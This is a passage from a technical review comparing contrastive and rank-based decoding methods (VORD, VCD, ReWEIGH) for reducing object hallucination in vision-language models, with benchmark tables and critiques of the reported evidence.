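| Random | 83.90 | 86.17 | 88.35 | 2.82 | 7.35 | 2.69 |
| Popular | 80.27 | 81.85 | 85.60 | 3.14 | 9.54 | 2.83 |
| Adversarial | 76.39 | 77.83 | 80.72 | 5.63 | 12.39 | 4.57 |

VORD has the best accuracy and the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in all three settings. On another model, InstructBLIP, the beam-search method OPERA is more accurate than VORD in the random setting (85.07% against 84.19%).

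Most of VORD's accuracy gain on LLaVA comes from finding more of the objects that are present rather than naming fewer absent ones. Half the POPE questions concern present objects, so accuracy on absent objects equals twice the overall accuracy, minus recall (the share of present objects the model finds). In the adversarial setting, recall rose from 77.42% to 85.27%, while accuracy on absent objects rose only from 75.36% to 76.17%. Accuracy on absent objects rose by 0.5 points in the random setting and 2.6 points in the popular setting.

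VCD's formula may explain its higher ECE. If "yes" leads "no" by 1.0 logit on the clean image and trails by 0.5 on the noisy one, VCD widens the lead to 2.5. Confidence in "yes" rises from 0.73 to 0.92, although the model has received no new evidence about the clean image.

The ECE for VORD is harder to interpret because rejection changes the probabilities used to calculate it. In the first yes/no case above, rejection raises the confidence in "yes" from 0.45 to 1.00. The plausibility cut also raises confidence to 1.00 whenever the top answer's probability exceeds five sixths. ECE calculated after these steps would treat all such answers as certain, while ECE calculated before them would pair VORD's answers with the original model's probabilities and so reveal little about the calibration of VORD's own output. The meaning of the improvement from 5.63 to 4.57 therefore depends on when the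 released code records confidence, and it would be preferable to report ECE both before and after these steps.

Neo and Chen had GPT-4o score open-ended descriptions of the 24 images in LLaVA-Bench. LLaVA-1.5 scored 4.41 out of 10 for accuracy with sampling, 5.20 with VCD and 5.88 with VORD. These scores are weaker evidence than the POPE results because they come from so few images and a single automatic judge.

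### Eleven ways to alter the image

Neo and Chen also compared VCD and VORD using eleven kinds of altered image on the MSCOCO part of POPE. They report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct).

| Alteration | Average margin | VCD | VORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.131 | 83.05 | 84.21 |
| Diffusion noise | 0.081 | 82.54 | 83.63 |
| Impulse noise | 0.059 | 82.32 | 83.16 |
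| Gaussian noise | 0.056 | 82.34 | 83.07 |
| Speckle noise | 0.055 | 82.23 | 82.87 |
| Contrast | 0.054 | 82.28 | 82.74 |
| Shot noise | 0.049 | 82.16 | 82.70 |
| Brightness | 0.034 | 82.37 | 81.97 |
| JPEG compression | 0.030 | 82.25 | 81.99 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.030 | 82.18 | 80.83 |
| Saturation | 0.027 | 82.11 | 81.46 |

VORD scores higher than VCD with the seven alterations that have the largest margins, and lower with the other four. Neo and Chen conclude that the alteration must be severe, since a mild one rarely triggers the ordering rule, but that does not explain why VORD scores lower than VCD with those four. The margin also shrinks when the original and altered images are similar, which makes the rule stricter, so VORD may be rejecting good answers because of trivial changes in probability. Counting the rejections for each alteration would show which explanation is right.

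The size of VORD's advantage also depends on how well VCD was set up. If these scores average the three POPE settings, VCD does worse here than in a later replication on the same photographs. Its F1 scores in that replication were 87.3, 85.5 and 81.7, and their average of 84.8 is higher than any score in the table.

### What the margin test reveals

In the most informative experiment on VORD, Neo and Chen varied the margin. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions in 14 subtasks, with four fixed margins and with the adaptive margin from the formula above.

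| Decoding | Total MME score |
|---|---|
| Regular sampling | 1,626 |
| VORD, $m = 0$ | 1,418 |
| VORD, $m = 0.25$ | 1,719 |
| VORD, $m = 0.50$ | 1,707 |
| VORD, $m = 0.75$ | 1,687 |
| VORD, adaptive $m$ | 1,728 |

Strictly enforcing the ordering, with a margin of 0, lowers the score by 208 points compared with regular sampling. On a yes/no question, the strict rule rejects whichever answer becomes more probable when the image is corrupted, however small the increase. If corruption raises the probability of a correct "no" from 0.80 to 0.81, VORD outputs "yes".

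At the other extreme, a margin of 0.75 rejects almost nothing, because an answer's probability would have to rise by more than 0.75, for example from 0.10 to 0.90. Yet the score is still 61 points above regular sampling, which is 60% of the full 102-point gain. This setting still applies the plausibility cut, which regular sampling does not use, so the cut probably produces much of the gain attributed to the ordering, although Neo and Chen did not test the cut alone.

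The remaining 40-point difference between a margin of 0.75 and the adaptive margin could be real, but the runs varied by about ±30 points. If those are standard deviations over three runs, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors. The adaptive margin's 8-point advantage over a fixed margin of 0.25 is much smaller than the variation between runs.

Neo and Chen say scores are lower at large margins because such margins "over-penalize predictions". But under the decoding rule, a larger margin rejects fewer words, so the decline, if real, would have to come from too little rejection.

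Setting the margin to 1 would turn off the ordering rule, since no probability can rise by more than 1, and leave only the plausibility cut. The difference in results between that run and one with the adaptive margin would measure what the ordering adds.

### Greedy decoding as the missing baseline

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) argues that VCD and similar methods do not reduce hallucination. It attributes their gains on POPE to the plausibility cut and a shift towards answering "yes".

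They first explain the cut with a question about a mobile phone that is not in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B assigns 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes", so sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the cut removes "yes" because 0.088 is just below 0.1 × 0.912 = 0.0912, and the model always answers "no", as it would with greedy decoding. With VORD's $\beta$ of 0.2, the cut removes the less likely answer whenever its probability is below about 0.167.

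Yin and colleagues used the same model and three photograph collections as Neo and Chen, but they did not test VORD. Their accuracies, averaged over the collections, can be compared with Neo and Chen's results.

| POPE setting | Sampling | Sampling with the cut | VCD with sampling | Greedy | VORD (Neo and Chen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.0 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Popular | 80.0 | 81.6 | 81.9 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
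| Adversarial | 76.7 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 80.7 |

Greedy decoding does about as well as VORD, and it needs only one run of the model and no altered image. The two studies' sampling results differ by no more than about 0.3 points, so their set-ups seem comparable. VORD might still improve greedy decoding, but Neo and Chen don't report results for the two combined.

Results on the MME perception subtasks support the same conclusion. Yin and colleagues report 1,282 for sampling, 1,392 for sampling with the cut and 1,475 for greedy decoding. Neo and Chen report 1,295 for sampling and 1,394 for VORD. The cut alone therefore scores almost the same as VORD, and greedy decoding scores higher than both. This comparison is less certain because Yin and colleagues do not say which model they tested on MME.

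### The shift towards "yes"

The cut accounts for only part of VCD's gain. On MSCOCO photographs in the random setting, it raised sampling accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4%, while VCD reached 87.8%. Yin and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to VCD's tendency to produce more "yes" answers.

When they gave LLaVA-1.5-7B only the noisy images, the share of "yes" answers fell from 39.2% to 28.2%. Subtracting this "no"-heavy output pushes the final answers towards "yes". With greedy decoding, VCD therefore helped where the model had said "yes" too rarely and hurt where it already said "yes" too often:

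| Test set | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, VCD | "Yes" answers, greedy | "Yes" answers, VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | 87.1 | 88.6 | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| GQA, adversarial | 80.9 | 78.0 | 54.0 | 63.3 |

A control rule changed the model's answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. The rule cannot detect hallucination, but it raised accuracy on MSCOCO in the random setting to 89.6%, more than VCD did.

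VORD's results look like a mixture of both effects. Its accuracy is close to that of greedy decoding, but its share of "yes" answers, calculated from its accuracy and recall, is about 3 to 4 points higher. That would happen if the cut made sampling resemble greedy decoding while the ordering rule mostly rejected "no". This explanation is an inference from averages in two studies, and counting the rejected "yes" and "no" answers would test it directly.

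Yin and colleagues also question the assumption that noise brings out the language prior. In their example, LLaVA wrongly counted four uncut fruits in the clean picture, then three, two and none as noise increased. Noise made it overlook objects instead of inventing them. By contrast, Leng and colleagues found that their models hallucinated common objects more often when the images were distorted. Both findings could be true, because noise can hide real objects in one picture and make the model guess common ones in another.

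### Does the change under noise identify hallucinations?

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured how far noise changed the logit lead of "yes" over "no" in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used the POPE questions on MSCOCO photographs that the model had answered "yes", including 257 hallucinations and 3,453 correct answers. If the language prior caused the hallucinations, "yes" should lose less of its lead for absent objects than for present ones.

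The change barely distinguished the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.523 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.55). On average, noise reduced the lead by 3.32 for hallucinations and 3.60 for correct answers. VCD therefore made "yes" more likely for 96.5% of the hallucinations it was meant to suppress.

For this model and this noise, the change in the lead of "yes" was almost useless for predicting hallucination. Self-introspective decoding (SID) weakens the image differently, by keeping only the visual tokens that the early layers treat as least important, and the resulting change in the lead was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.691. But SID raised the lead of "yes" for hallucinations by 1.61 on average, so using it to correct answers would still push most of them in the wrong direction.

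Bendre and colleagues then replaced the VCD adjustment with the same constant for every question. The best constant reached an accuracy of 86.86%, against 85.49% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose the constant using the test questions, which gives it some advantage, but this should be small with only one adjustable number and 9,000 questions.

In image descriptions, greedy decoding was again the strongest baseline. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mentioned an absent object.

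| Model | Sampling | VCD | Sampling with the cut | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4 | 57.2 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2 | 28.8 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.5 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 29.4 |

VCD used the same cut, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, but did worse than the cut alone on every model. The subtraction seems to have cancelled part of the cut's benefit. The layer-by-layer analysis and the AUROC values cover only one older model and one benchmark, so the evidence for why VCD fails is narrower than the evidence that it does.

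*CONCOR* comes closest to a reply. Chen, Li and colleagues agree that the cut and a preference for "yes" can distort benchmark scores, but their results do not count against every contrastive method. In their yes/no test, VCD raised the share of present objects found from 74.36% to 76.64%, but also raised the share of absent objects wrongly given a "yes" from 8.11% to 10.36%. AvisC, which selects visual tokens by attention, improved on both original rates, with 76.02% and 7.04%.

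To measure the correction separately, Chen and colleagues built five-option questions from 2,000 MSCOCO photographs, each with at least one real object and at least one absent object. Some absent objects often appear in similar scenes, and others rarely do. They compared how much the logits of real and absent objects fell in the contrastive run, at the same position and without a plausibility cut. They report that some methods consistently favour the real objects, while others make large corrections but also more errors.

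Their design comes close to testing within-image order directly. It produces logits for the same candidates with the clean image and, for VCD, with a noisy one. An experimenter could use these logits to calculate Kendall's tau or count how often an object in the image ranks below an absent one.

### The VORD loss

VORD can also act during training. For a target word $y$, Neo and Chen add this penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high probability for the target:

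$$L_{\mathrm{VORD}} = \max\bigl(p_s(y) - p_0(y) + m,\; 0\bigr)^{\psi}$$

The power $\psi$ is 1 or 2. The penalty is zero only if the target's probability is at least $m$ higher with the clean image than with the altered image.

Raising the margin $m$ therefore makes decoding more lenient but the training loss stricter. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.60 with the clean image and 0.55 with the altered one, and $m$ is 0.131. The decoding rule accepts the word, and would accept it even if altering the image had raised its probability slightly. For $\psi = 1$, the loss penalises the word by 0.081 because its probability fell by only 0.05, which is less than $m$.

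As written, the penalty also applies to words that the text makes certain. For example, the second half of a familiar name might have a probability of 0.99 with either image, which is reasonable if the first half determines it. The penalty then equals the margin, and training can reduce it only by making the word less probable with the altered image, even though that image is irrelevant to the word. Applying the penalty only to words that depend on the image would avoid this.

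Neo and Chen claim that the loss is convex, which would make optimisation easier because any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. The loss is convex in the difference $p_s(y) - p_0(y)$, but training adjusts the model's weights, and the probabilities are nonlinear functions of those weights, so the loss may not be convex in the weights.

A model with a single weight $w$ shows that the loss need not be convex in a model's weights. Let $p_0 = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, with $p_s$ fixed at 0.9 and $m$ at 0.1. With $\psi = 1$, the loss is $1 - p_0$, which is 0.982 at $w = -4$ and 0.500 at $w = 0$. If the loss were convex, its value at the midpoint, $w = -2$, would be at most their average of 0.741, but it is 0.881. The squared version is also not convex in $w$, so the convexity claim gives no guarantee about training a real network.

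The loss improved accuracy on POPE, but it did not improve calibration. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with $\psi = 2$ and regular sampling:

| Setting | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, VORD loss | ECE, baseline | ECE, VORD loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.90 | 85.80 | 2.82 | 3.01 |
| Popular | 80.27 | 82.78 | 3.14 | 3.56 |
| Adversarial | 76.39 | 78.73 | 5.63 | 5.85 |

ECE rose in all twelve comparisons that Neo and Chen report, covering two model sizes, two powers and three settings. The increases were small, from 0.09 to 0.71 points, but they weigh against the idea that enforcing this ordering calibrates a model.

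The evidence on hallucination is more encouraging for the loss than for the decoding rule. In the adversarial setting, accuracy on absent objects rose from 75.36% to 79.42%, while recall rose by only 0.6 points. The trained model seems to have made fewer false claims instead of just answering "yes" more often. In the same setting, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on absent objects fell slightly, from 77.97% to 77.84%. The smaller model's baseline figures are identical to those for LLaVA-1.5 in the decoding experiment, so a replication should give the baseline and the VORD model the same fine-tuning.

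### ReWEIGH and word ranks inside the image

ReWEIGH, by Jeong and colleagues, uses word rankings obtained from the model's internal vectors at each image position, and it doesn't need an altered image. If "dog" ranks near the top at many positions, the image probably supports that word.

For word $a$, with rank $r_j(a)$ at position $j$ and $|P|$ image positions, the evidence score is the average reciprocal rank:

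$$E(a) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P}\frac{1}{r_j(a)}$$

If "fork" ranked 50th, 100th, 200th and 1,000th at an image's four positions, its score would be (0.020 + 0.010 + 0.005 + 0.001)/4 = 0.009. This score means little by itself, because some words rank high in almost any image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, differences between words accounted for 66.4% of the variation in the scores.

ReWEIGH therefore compares each word with its own typical score. Jeong and colleagues had the model describe 500 unlabelled MSCOCO photographs and recorded the score of every word that was a plausible next word at some step. The median for word $a$ is its reference $b(a)$, and the median over all words is $b_0$. During generation, ReWEIGH lowers the logit of a candidate whose evidence is below its reference:

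$$z'(a) = z(a) - c \cdot \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{b(a) - E(a)}{b_0}\right)\right)$$

The constant $c$ is the largest possible penalty. If "fork" has a reference of 0.015 and evidence of 0.009, and $b_0$ is 0.012, it receives half the maximum penalty. With $c = 1$, its logit falls by 0.5, which would put "carrot" first if "fork" had led by 0.3, but not if it had led by 1.5.

Jeong and colleagues avoided the main weakness of the VCD and VORD experiments by comparing ReWEIGH with greedy decoding. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention an object absent from the image.

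| Model | Greedy | VCD | ReWEIGH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.6 | 59.0 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6 | 33.8 | 25.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 49.6 | 56.2 | 46.0 |

ReWEIGH achieved this without making the models mention fewer real objects. An F1 score that rewards both correct and complete object mentions rose slightly for all three models. OPERA reduced Qwen's figure further, to 20.2%, but lowered Qwen's F1 score from 70.8 to 63.8. ReWEIGH adds only about 2.4% to total running time, whereas VCD roughly doubles the time per word.

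Two controls suggest that the ranks carry information about the particular image. When Jeong and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the evidence scores from a different photograph, 50.2% of descriptions contained an absent object, and only about a third of the improvement remained. That third must come from a general tendency to suppress certain words. When they replaced ranks with averaged probabilities and kept the average penalty the same, the figure was 50.0%, which supports using ranks.

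ReWEIGH made almost no difference on yes/no questions. Accuracy on AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, stayed at 71.96% for LLaVA-1.5 and rose from 77.85% to 78.19% for Qwen2.5-VL. This is unsurprising because "yes" and "no" do not name anything visible.

ReWEIGH needs access to the model's internal vectors, so it cannot run through a closed commercial interface. Each model also needs its own reference table, layer and maximum penalty. Jeong and colleagues used different MSCOCO photographs for calibration and for the main test, but both sets show the same kinds of scene. All their experiments were in English.

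ReWEIGH never compares a clean image with a damaged one, so it neither measures nor enforces rank consistency. Its references may also be wrong for poor images. Blur could lower the evidence for a real object below a reference learned from clear photographs, so ReWEIGH would penalise a correct word. Jeong and colleagues reported no test on blurred or noisy images. Comparing references from clear photographs with references from equally damaged ones would show whether the method needs recalibrating for each level of damage.
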